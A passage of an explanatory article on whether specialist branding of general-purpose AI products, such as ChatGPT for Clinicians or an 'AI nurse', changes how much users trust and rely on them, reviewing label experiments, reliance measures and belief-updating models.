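# Does specialist branding of general-purpose AI models change how much users rely on them?

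## What specialist branding is and how reliance is measured

Specialist branding is a name, description or persona that presents an AI product as an expert in one field or a tool for it, such as "AI lawyer", "AI nurse" or "clinical assistant". Many products with this branding run on a general-purpose model, which is a language model built to answer questions and do tasks in any field, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A specialist product is any AI product that a company offers for one field, whether or not it has changed the underlying model.

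ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, launched in April 2026, are convenient to compare because OpenAI makes both. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes the specialist product as "a version of ChatGPT for verified clinicians in the United States". Doctors and pharmacists sign in with an ordinary ChatGPT account, pass a licence check, and can then use a menu to switch between their ordinary workspace and the clinician one. The clinician workspace adds a search over medical sources with citations, ready-made workflows for tasks like referral letters, and starter prompts, but it lacks image generation.

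ChatGPT for Clinicians is a specialist product that runs on general-purpose models. OpenAI's launch tests compared GPT-5.4 inside the clinician workspace with plain GPT-5.4, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The workspace version scored 59.0 and the plain version 48.1 on OpenAI's own benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced agents that operate medical-record software by clicking and typing. Clinicians can use them in ChatGPT for Clinicians, among other places, according to OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026). The agents also run on general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, as Pennic (2026) reported in *HLTH26*. OpenAI has also worked on how ordinary ChatGPT handles health questions, which more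 than 230 million people ask it each week, according to the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI credits physician-led evaluation for part of the improvement in the model those people were using by June.

So the two products do differ, but by less than their names suggest. One question is whether the specialist label makes people rely on the answers more than they would rely on the same answers from a general chatbot. Another is whether the product behaves differently enough to justify that extra reliance. Evidence on one question doesn't answer the other, because a company can change a product's name or its behavior without changing both.

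### What a maker can change

A company can change roughly six things to turn a general-purpose model into a specialist product, and most products combine several of these changes.

| Change | How it works | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Name and persona | The maker gives the product a title, a look or a manner, such as that of a nurse | All of it |
| System prompt | The maker gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything | Usually only the effects, such as tone or length |
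| Retrieval | Software fetches documents from a database and gives them to the model to base its answer on | The citations, if the product displays them, but not what the search missed |
| Fine-tuning | The maker trains an existing model further on chosen examples, for instance medical or legal ones | Nothing directly |
| Restrictions on topics | The maker blocks or redirects some kinds of request | A refusal, if the user happens to run into one |
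| Human review | Experts check answers, either a sample before release or each one before it reaches the user | Whatever the maker chooses to report |

The rows overlap a little. A persona can be only part of how the product is presented, which doesn't affect the answers, or the maker can write it into the system prompt ("you are an experienced nurse"), where it becomes part of the model's input and may change the text. None of the six guarantees better answers.

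The clinician workspace shows how hard it is to tell these changes apart from outside. Users can see the citations and starter prompts, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI fine-tuned the model for this product. A company spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the models behind it "are trained on" leading PubMed journals "as well as constrained web search" of bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration. This statement does not distinguish training from retrieval, and a doctor using the product could not distinguish them either. The company reports that its physician advisers have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, but those cover both clinicians' and patients' uses of ChatGPT and are a check on the models in general. Nobody reviews an individual answer before the doctor reads it. OpenAI leaves that to the doctor, who remains responsible for care decisions and is supposed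 to verify the information independently.

Users reliably see only the name, so it is an obvious basis for guessing the rest. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) suggests that people may judge an "AI nurse" differently from a general chatbot even when both have similar architectures, especially if they assume that the nurse had different training data or works to a stricter standard of evidence. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and found that perceived expertise was one of the two strongest predictors of overall trust among seven qualities, while human-likeness and reputation were not significant predictors. This correlation among people rating one general chatbot makes a label effect plausible but doesn't demonstrate one. Demonstrating it requires a label-only experiment,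 in which people see the same content and only the description of its source differs.

### Trust, reliance and how researchers measure them

Trust is a user's belief that a system is competent and well-meaning. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects the system's output. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones.

The distinction between belief and behaviour matters when measuring reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance strictly as behaviour. Under this definition, a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied, regardless of how they would have answered a questionnaire about trust. Bouyzourn and Birch, however, define trust in ChatGPT as "calibrated reliance" but measure it by asking students for a rating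 from 1 to 5. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, went through 729 search results and found only 22 experiments that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether people relied on AI at the right moments.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, participants read a conversation in which a fictional patient received health advice. They rated the credibility of the advice from 1 ("not at all credible") to 5 ("extremely credible"), and whether the patient should take it from 1 ("definitely no") to 4 ("definitely yes"). The second item measures intention to follow advice, which is closer to behaviour, but only slightly, because participants were deciding for a fictional patient.

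Most behavioural measures of reliance come from a two-stage procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. However, a participant can agree with the AI without being influenced by it. The switch fraction therefore covers only the questions on which the two initially disagreed, and is the share of those on which the participant switched to the AI's answer. Suppose someone initially agrees with the AI on 70 questions out of 100 and switches on 12 of the other 30. The agreement fraction is 82%, which looks like heavy reliance, but the switch fraction is 40%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation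 given that it differs from their own, and leaves reliance undefined when the two coincide.

Neither fraction shows whether switching was a good idea, so researchers split the cases by whether the AI was right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. It defines overreliance as the share of wrong AI answers that users switch to, and underreliance as the share of right AI answers that they don't switch to. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two stricter measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

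Two experiments can report different amounts of overreliance from identical behaviour if they count it differently. Under the older way of counting, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person who starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI give a wrong answer and ends with a wrong answer has overrelied. The stricter pair excludes this case because the person had no right answer to abandon.

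For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a patient first expects to recover in 10 days, the AI estimates 20 and the patient settles on 16, the weight is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, which is another form of the disagreement problem. The weight also measures only how far the person moved toward the advice, not whether this made their estimate more accurate. If the true recovery time was 11 days, the patient's first estimate was closer than the final one.

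Finally, researchers can record how often people check answers, for example by logging clicks on the cited sources. A person who skips the sources and happens to receive a correct answer counts the same in the switch fraction as one who checked carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance even when the other measures show no problem. This seems especially relevant to specialist branding, because a label could plausibly work by persuading people that someone else has already done the checking.

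All of these measures fit chatbots imperfectly because they were developed for systems that gave one recommendation, such as a diagnosis from a fixed list. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that in a long conversation, a user may adopt the model's framing of a problem while doubting a particular fact, or accept half of an answer, and there may be no single moment of decision to record. They propose measures such as how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft and whether the user achieved their goal, assessed days or weeks later if necessary.

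### Why ratings and behaviour can diverge

Trust ratings are much easier to collect than data on behaviour, but they often can't replace it. Trust affects whether people intend to rely on a model, but so do other factors, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. Someone may doubt a chatbot's legal knowledge and still follow its answer because seeing a lawyer would mean waiting and paying. A user who rates a medical product highly may still look up every dose because it takes only ten seconds.

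In the interviews and think-aloud sessions reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students thought more highly of human experts than of AI systems as sources of knowledge, but they turned to the AI because it was socially easier to approach. This qualitative work with students can't show how common the pattern is, but it does show that people can trust one source more and still rely on another.

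Another reason is that a rating is usually a broad impression of a system, while reliance happens one answer at a time, as Raees and Papangelis stress. A user with a fixed opinion of a product can be good or bad at spotting which of its answers are wrong. The scale may also be a problem. Each participant in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues saw only one source, so a 4 out of 5 for ChatGPT might mean "good for a chatbot", while a 4 for a nurse might mean "good for a nurse". The two sources could then get the same rating even if people would rely on them differently.

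A specialist label may raise credibility scores without changing users' behaviour, or it may change how often they open the sources without affecting the scores.

### When extra reliance is warranted

Suppose a label does increase reliance. Whether that is bad depends on the product, and some invented numbers make the dependence clear.

A product gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without a specialist label, a user accepts 87.5% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. With the label, the user accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. When the user rejects an answer, they use a fallback, such as their own judgement or a web search, that is right 60% of the time. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for a product that is right 90 times in 100, with the same acceptance rates.

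| Product | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Right after fallback | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right, no label | 70 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 82 |
| 80 right, label | 76 | 16 | 8 | 4.8 | 80.8 |
| 90 right, no label | 78.75 | 5 | 16.25 | 9.75 | 88.5 |
| 90 right, label | 85.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 89.4 |

With the weaker product, the label reduces the user's correct decisions by 1.2 per 100. Underreliance falls from 12.5% of right answers to 5%, but overreliance rises from 50% of wrong answers to 80%. The user then does only slightly better than someone who accepts every answer and makes 80 correct decisions per 100. With the better product, the label changes the user's habits in the same way but adds 0.9 correct decisions per 100.

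To find where the sign changes, let p be the product's accuracy and f the accuracy of the fallback. Let a be the rise in the acceptance of right answers (here 0.075) and b the rise in the acceptance of wrong ones (here 0.30). Each extra right answer that the user accepts is a gain only if the fallback would have failed, which happens with probability 1 − f. Each extra wrong answer is a loss only if the fallback would have succeeded, with probability f. So the change in correct decisions per answer is

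p × a × (1 − f) − (1 − p) × b × f

With the numbers above this is 0.03p − 0.18(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.18 ÷ 0.21, or about 85.7%. Below that accuracy the label does harm, and above it the label helps. When a and b are both positive, the general condition is

p ÷ (1 − p) > (b ÷ a) × (f ÷ (1 − f))

Extra reliance is warranted when the additional answers people accept are right more often than what they would have used instead. At 80% accuracy, the label leads people to accept 6 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. Half of these are right, compared with 60% for the fallback, so the extra reliance isn't warranted. At 90% accuracy, they accept 6.75 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones, so 69% are right and the extra reliance is warranted.

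How accurate the product must be before the label helps users depends heavily on their fallback. If the fallback is a colleague who is right 90% of the time, the product must be about 97.3% accurate. If it is a guess that is right 30% of the time, about 63.2% is enough. The same label on the same product could therefore harm a hospital doctor and help a patient with nobody to ask. The required accuracy also depends on the ratio b ÷ a. A label that increased acceptance of right and wrong answers equally would help as soon as the product was more accurate than the fallback, and one that somehow increased acceptance of only right answers would help at any accuracy.

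Simplifications in the example overstate the label's harm in some ways and understate it in others. The example ignores drawbacks of the fallback such as delay, so the count of correct decisions leaves out the benefit of a product that saves someone a week's wait. It also treats all errors as equally serious, which is misleading if the product's mistakes are wrong doses and the fallback's are needless trips to the pharmacy. Questions the product gets wrong are probably hard for the fallback too. If the fallback is right on 65% of the questions the product gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, its overall accuracy is still 60% when the product's is 80%, but the label leads to 0.3 fewer correct decisions instead of 1.2 fewer.

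The arithmetic also separates the effect of a specialist label from the effect of technical improvements. Suppose technical work raises accuracy from 80% to 90% and the label is introduced at the same time. The user goes from 82 correct decisions to 89.4, and may well credit the specialist product with all 7.4. But 6.5 of those come from the better answers and would have come under the old name. The label adds the other 0.9, and does so only because accuracy rose.

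## Experiments that change only the specialist label

### Specialist televisions, wine agents and robots

Researchers tested specialist labels on machines long before chatbots. In the early 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, showed people news and entertainment programmes on two identical television sets, saying they normally used one set for news and the other for entertainment. Viewers found the news "newsier" on the news set and the entertainment more "entertaining" on the entertainment set, the Stanford University News Service reported in 1992.

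Paul Dourish's review of *The Media Equation*, the 1996 book in which Reeves and Nass summarised this research, describes the design more fully. Some viewers watched everything on a television with a sign reading "news and entertainment television". Others watched the same news segments on a "news television" and the same entertainment segments on an "entertainment television". The second group rated the news as more informative and objective, and the entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable. The signs couldn't change the programmes, so the experiment isolates the effect of labels about as well as an experiment can.

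Reeves and Nass explained the difference by arguing that people think less of a "jack of all trades" than of a specialist, and that they apply this social rule to machines too. Nass and Moon later listed the finding as an example of "premature cognitive commitment", in which someone accepts a label on first seeing it and doesn't reconsider. Dourish was unconvinced because viewers might have taken the signs to mean specialist networks rather than specialist television sets, a reading that a second experiment by Reeves and Nass supported. In that case, Dourish argues, viewers may have been using what they knew about how television companies finance and schedule the news.

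This dispute affects when a specialist label should raise trust in an AI. If people follow the rule without thinking, any specialist name should raise trust in any machine. If they are instead inferring something about the maker, the name should raise trust only while they believe that specialist makers do better work than general ones, and that belief can change.

By 2010 researchers had moved on to web agents, programs that recommend products in an online shop. Koh and Sundar (2010), in *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, gave 140 people a wine-shopping task with an agent labelled either a specialist or a generalist. The specialist label raised trust in the agent, and also in the website and the product descriptions, even though it described only the agent.

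*Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents* (Koh and Sundar, 2010) describes a separate wine experiment with 124 people. The agent, the website and the computer were each labelled as a specialist or a generalist, which made eight combinations with only 15 or 16 people in each. Specialist labels affected both trust and the time people took to decide on a purchase, and one label's effect depended on the others. Decision time is the closest these older experiments came to measuring behaviour, but it doesn't measure reliance, because a shopper can decide quickly either because they accept the recommendation or because they have stopped reading it.

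Koh and Sundar examined the authority heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people accept a claim because an expert source made it. The alternative is systematic processing, in which people weigh the content itself. A shopper who uses the heuristic notices that the agent is labeled a wine specialist, takes this as a sign of expertise, and accepts each recommendation without examining it. The label won't have this effect if the shopper overlooks it, doubts that it means anything, or can judge the wine directly. Specialist labels should therefore matter most where people can't assess the content, as may be the case with wine. They should also make people check recommendations less, so the heuristic could affect reliance as well as ratings.

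Later experiments extended the idea to machines with bodies or faces. In Sah, Yoo and Sundar (2011), *Are specialist robots better than generalist robots?*, a humanoid robot presented as either a specialist or a generalist taught 38 people a six-minute exercise lesson. Specialisation influenced affective trust, which is closer to a feeling about the robot than a judgement of its skill. Participants who were more prone to immersion also rated the specialist robot as more intelligent. The evidence is weak because each robot was tested with only about 19 people.

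Liew and Tan (2018), in *Exploring the effects of specialist versus generalist embodied virtual agents*, randomly assigned 132 undergraduates to one of two versions of an online shop that sold several kinds of product. One version had animated specialist agents and the other had a single generalist. The specialists increased perceived expertise, the credibility of the information, trust in the website and the intention to buy, and the effects were stronger for women than for men. Tan and Liew (2020), in *Designing Embodied Virtual Agents as Product Specialists in a Multi-Product Category E-Commerce*, found similar results in a follow-up with 122 people, in which the agents introduced themselves as specialists and kept to their own product categories. However, the specialist shop had several agents while the generalist shop had one. Having several agents gave shoppers a stronger sense of social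 presence, which accounted for part of the extra trust in the website. Some of the apparent effect of specialism in both experiments may therefore come from the number of agents.

Specialisation can also make people less willing to rely on an agent. Baccelloni, De Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Too Narrow to Help?*, built a working recommendation agent and tested it in three studies with 705 participants. People were less willing to accept recommendations from the specialised version. They thought it had a narrower range of knowledge, and they felt less in control of the choice. People who knew little about the product were the most reluctant. However, "specialised" here means that the agent kept to the user's own past preferences, whereas an "AI nurse" claims expertise in a field, so the result can't be compared directly with the wine experiments. It does suggest that a specialist label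 could reduce reliance if users suspect that an expert in one field will miss whatever lies outside it.

### The AI nurse experiment

Among experiments on generative AI, the one by Landrum and colleagues comes closest to testing specialist branding as companies use it. In July 2025 they randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to one of three sources of health advice. "Nurse Dobson" was a licensed human nurse who replied through an online patient portal. The "AI nurse" was a custom-trained generative AI that used medical data to simulate a health professional. The third was ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose AI that can provide health information but is "not purpose-built for clinical use".

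Each participant read three conversations between a fictional patient and the same source. The questions were whether someone trying to lower their cholesterol should eat eggs, whether someone with chest discomfort should go to the emergency room, and whether to freeze eggs for a later pregnancy. The advice in the first two conversations was accurate but came in either an intuitive or a counterintuitive version. For example, the counterintuitive dietary advice endorsed full-fat dairy and recommended cutting carbohydrates. The first two rows below are averages over those two conversations, and the last two rows are ratings of the source after all three.

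| Measure | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should take it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The human nurse scored significantly higher than both AI sources on every measure. The AI nurse averaged slightly lower than the other AI source each time, but none of these differences was significant.

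The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice 3.12, with a wider gap for chest pain (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20). When participants rated whether the patient should take the advice, intuitiveness explained about five times as much of the variation as the source did. This is consistent with people judging advice by whether it sounds right, which would reduce the influence of a label.

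People who were more sceptical of medicine did respond to the specialist label. Landrum and colleagues measured this scepticism with four statements, such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18), but there was no such link for ChatGPT (r = −0.04). The published regression coefficients suggest that people one standard deviation above average in scepticism rate the AI nurse about 0.17 standard deviations more competent than ChatGPT, while people one standard deviation below average rate it about 0.25 less competent. An average effect near zero could therefore hide a label that raises perceived competence among some people and lowers it among others.

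Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appeals to sceptics because it claims medical knowledge but is independent of the medical establishment. If so, specialist branding would work best on people less inclined to see a doctor, who might use the product instead. But this analysis was exploratory, and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in competence ratings. The researchers also did not test whether sceptics were more likely to follow the AI nurse's advice.

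### How far the null result reaches

The experiment was large enough for its results to make a big label effect on ratings unlikely. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference in credibility between ChatGPT and the AI nurse runs from about 0.2 points in ChatGPT's favour to less than 0.1 in the AI nurse's favour. By comparison, participants rated the human nurse 0.40 points more credible than the AI nurse.

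Inattention can't explain the result either. Landrum and colleagues immediately removed anyone who failed to identify the source correctly, so everyone in the final sample had noticed the label. This should have made an effect easier to find than among ordinary users, some of whom ignore product descriptions. Removing people after random assignment could bias the comparison, because those who remember "AI nurse" may differ from those who remember "ChatGPT". The final groups were similar in size, 527 and 487, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers deleted the removed participants' data, so nobody can check further.

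The setting is a more serious limitation. Participants had no symptoms of their own and nothing at stake. None of the medical advice was clearly wrong, so the experiment could not detect overreliance. A label might not change how people rate good advice but still make them slower to notice bad advice.

One explanation Landrum and colleagues offer is that each participant saw only one source. Someone who sees "AI nurse" and "ChatGPT" side by side might well prefer the AI nurse for a medical question. That preference would matter when people choose a product, but less once they are using it, because they then see only one name, as the participants did.

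Another of their explanations is that ChatGPT is a strong, familiar brand, while the AI nurse was new to people. The students whom Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed rated ChatGPT moderate to high on most dimensions of trust, so the specialist may have had little room to do better. If familiarity were the main reason, though, experienced users of generative AI should have favoured ChatGPT over the AI nurse more than inexperienced users did. For perceived competence, the difference was in that direction but small and not significant (p = 0.34). This test is imperfect because people who have never used ChatGPT have often heard of it.

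The comparison also differs from the real market because the AI nurse had a specialist description but no known maker, while ChatGPT for Clinicians has both a specialist description and the ChatGPT name. If familiarity helped ChatGPT in the experiment as much as the specialist description helped the AI nurse, the two effects would have cancelled out, and a product with both advantages could still gain from its specialist label.

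An earlier experiment avoids the brand problem. *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) compared arguments labelled "AI-generated" with the same arguments from "an AI that has been explicitly trained on medical data". It did the same for finance and politics, and also included expert and ordinary human sources. The 199 British participants read a dialogue in which one character shows another an argument, for instance for a stomach drug named Celunova, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the second character was to be persuaded. The drug was fictional, so participants could have no prior opinion of it.

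| Field | AI-generated | AI trained on data from the field | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 57.3 | 76.8 |
| Finance | 49.8 | 55.0 | 69.3 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 61.7 | 73.2 |

The specialist AI label did not score significantly higher than the plain one in any field. No brand was involved, so ChatGPT's reputation can't be the whole reason for such null results. But all three differences favour the specialist, and with roughly 50 people per label, each is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Even the difference between a medical doctor and an average citizen (76.8 against 71.2) was not significant, which suggests that the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect of expertise from any source.

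In a pilot, people rated the expert labels as significantly more reliable than the ordinary ones. So people may think a medically trained AI sounds more reliable without finding its argument more convincing.

The largest of these experiments measured participants' own opinions. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The participants then read a message in favour of it and answered again. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers attributed them to an "expert AI model", a human policy expert or nobody. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The expert AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Labelling also had no significant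 effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

This experiment has no general-purpose AI group, so it can't isolate the effect of the word "expert". If "AI" lowered persuasion by two points and "expert" raised it by two, the result would look the same. The experiment does show that presenting a message as the work of an expert AI gave it little or no advantage over leaving the author unnamed. Teigen and colleagues did find a penalty for AI labels, perhaps partly because their participants were predicting someone else's reaction. People may expect a label to sway others more than it sways them. If so, ratings made on behalf of a fictional patient could also overstate a label's effect.

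### What people do under different personas

Ratings and behaviour also diverged in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), in which participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but final donations did not differ between the three groups. The experiment varied more than the label, because the AI advisers gave more facts and reasons than the human ones.

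A specialist label could plausibly affect reliance by changing how competent the model seems. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot was and how far it tailored its replies to the user's context. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance, and that result was only just significant (p = 0.04). But the AI nurse label did not raise average competence ratings, which suggests it would have had little effect on reliance in this way. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* relied on AI because it was accessible and anonymous, not because they thought it expert, so a label that changes only perceived expertise may not affect that kind of reliance.

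One recent experiment, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025), did record decisions on right and wrong answers. Its 61 participants were community health workers, known as ASHAs, in rural Rajasthan, India. None had used a chatbot based on a language model before. The researchers presented the same health content under four chatbot identities. Info-Bot was a plain robot, ASHA-Bot quoted what most ASHAs in the area do, ASHA-Friend-Bot told a story about a fellow ASHA, and Health-Dept-Bot displayed the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines. Each worker looked at four mock-up chats and decided whether to follow the advice in each. The table combines routine and ambiguous questions, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

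| Identity | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Info-Bot | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| ASHA-Bot | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Acceptance of right answers hardly varied, but acceptance of wrong ones varied widely. Ratings of good advice, like those Landrum and colleagues collected, would have missed nearly all of this variation. Preferences would have been misleading. ASHA-Friend-Bot won 53 of its 61 side-by-side comparisons, while Health-Dept-Bot won only 11.

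The result is also the opposite of what the authority heuristic predicts, since workers were least likely to accept answers uncritically from the most official identity. Several workers said that the formal tone made them stop and think, and one said that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". Another, simpler reason may be that workers could check Health-Dept-Bot's wrong answers, which misstated guidelines they had learned in training, but could not check a story about a colleague in the same way. A patient using an "AI doctor" has no such training and might respond to an official voice quite differently.

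These figures also need caution because some of the percentages rest on very few decisions, such as one wrong answer accepted out of 11. The paper prints identical regression coefficients for the routine and the ambiguous questions, which looks like an error or an unexplained pooling of the data, so the raw counts are safer to use. The identities changed the wording of each answer as well as the name above it. All four chatbots were for health workers, so the paper compares a government voice with a colleague's voice, not a specialist model with a general-purpose one.

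In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people search for health information with one of two chatbot personas, which differed in warmth and formality. They conclude that persona design is a promising way to influence how often people use the source pages. The effect of persona on source checking also depended on health literacy, the ability to find and understand health information. Neither persona was a general-purpose assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether a specialist name makes people check sources less.

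In the earlier persona studies that Degachi and colleagues review, users did not consistently respond better to personas with higher professional status. Users of one health chatbot rated it as less usable when it was presented as a nursing student than as a doctor or nurse. In another study, younger people bonded more with an expert persona and older people with a peer. In a third, people were less likely to describe an agent as competent when it referred to professionals at a local hospital, perhaps because this made it seem like those professionals' assistant.

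### Why the older experiments found an effect

The one-source-per-person design poorly explains why the AI nurse result differs from the older results, because the television, wine and shopping experiments also compared separate groups and found effects. However, in the television and shopping experiments, people in the specialist group encountered more than one specialist. Someone who watches a "news television" and then an "entertainment television" will almost certainly notice that each has its own job. Landrum's AI nurse was not paired with another specialist that could draw attention to its specialism.

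Differences in method probably account for part of the gap. The shopping experiments changed the number of agents along with the label. Most of the older samples were small, and journals are more likely to publish small experiments when they find an effect, so the published effects are probably too large on average. The two newer experiments with more than 1,500 participants found no overall benefit from an expert AI label. Neither repeats the older designs, so they can't show that the older effects were false.

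A specialist label may also matter less when people can judge the content themselves. Few shoppers can tell whether a wine description is accurate, whereas most adults have some idea of what to do about chest pain. This explanation fits the authority heuristic and the large effect of intuitive advice in Landrum's experiment. It fits the Celunova experiment less well, because participants knew nothing about the drug and the specialist AI label still made almost no difference in health, but that experiment was too small to settle the point.

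The biggest change is probably in what people think of the generalist. In the wine experiments, the alternative to a specialist was a web agent with no reputation for expertise. In 2025 it was ChatGPT, which many participants had used for many kinds of tasks. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people may already see general-purpose AI as competent in many fields, including health. The jack-of-all-trades rule assumes that breadth comes at the expense of depth, and regular users of a good general chatbot have reason to doubt that this is true of AI. Dourish's view of the television experiment would predict this change, because an inference about who does better work should change with the evidence. Trust also changes as people watch a system succeed or fail, which could reduce any initial advantage from a label.

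This explanation is plausible but untested. It predicts that a specialist label should still help when the alternative is an unfamiliar or mediocre general-purpose model, but no experiment has varied both the label and the model it is compared with. Even if the explanation is right, people may still respond to other claims about an AI's abilities. Wadhwa and colleagues cite an experiment by Kollerup and colleagues in which written cues about an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity changed users' trust ratings, although the medical information stayed the same. Such specific claims may influence users more than a job title does.

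None of these experiments compares a specialist name with a general-purpose one and records whether people accept right and wrong answers. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could present one model under two names, have people ask it their own questions or questions with money at stake, include a known share of wrong answers, and log changes of mind and clicks on sources. But the test would have to be large to detect a small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share of wrong answers people accept, as in the invented example earlier, researchers would need about 36 independent decisions on wrong answers under each name. For a rise from 50% to 55%, they would need about 1,560.

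## Experiments on expectations and experience

Most of the label experiments measured people's opinions at only one point in time. In the AI nurse experiment, for instance, participants read three short conversations and gave their ratings, so we don't know what they would have thought after reading thirty. People use specialist products repeatedly, and that experience could correct the expectations set by a product's name.

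### How experience corrects an expectation

Psychologists and economists describe this correction as belief updating. A user starts with an estimate of how often the product is right, raises it after each success they see and lowers it after each failure. How far it moves depends on how firm it was at the start. The usual model, the beta-binomial, expresses firmness as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Someone who starts at 90% with a firmness of 10 behaves as if they had already seen ten answers, nine of them right. After each real answer,

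new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) ÷ (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the firmness, and t is the number of real answers seen so far.

Suppose an "AI lawyer" is right 60% of the time. The name leads one user to expect 90% accuracy. Another user sees the same model under a plain name and expects 70%. Both have a firmness of 10. The table shows their average estimates of the model's accuracy under three assumptions about what they find out.

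| What users find out | Specialist name, after 10 answers | Specialist name, after 40 | Plain name, after 40 | Both, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each answer was right | 75% | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Whether one answer in five was right (they ignore the rest) | 85% | 77% | 66% | 60% |
| They spot a quarter of the wrong answers and count everything else as right | 90% | 90% | 86% | 90% |

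When users get feedback on every answer, the label's effect shrinks from 20 points to 4 after forty answers. When they get feedback on only one answer in five, the effect is still 11 points, because they have learned from just eight answers. Users who miss most errors are worse off. To them the product seems to be right 90% of the time, which confirms the expectation the specialist name created. The label's effect fades for them too, but only because users who started out expecting 70% accuracy become just as overconfident.

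A label could also make the starting estimate firmer without raising it. If the first user's 90% estimate had a firmness of 30, ten answers with full feedback would lower it to 82.5% instead of 75%. The label experiments so far would not have detected this effect because they measured how highly people rated a source, not how firmly they held that opinion.

### What people carry from one task to the next

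*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's updating with this model. Its 240 US participants worked with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks of ten questions each, making 7,200 decisions in total. The tasks were judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions, and varied the order of the tasks. On each question, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

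To calculate how far a perfect Bayesian would have moved, the researchers needed to know how firm each person's starting estimate was. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong. Someone who would go from 70% to 71% after a correct answer holds the estimate as firmly as if it were based on about 29 earlier answers, while someone who would jump to 85% holds it as if it were based on only one.

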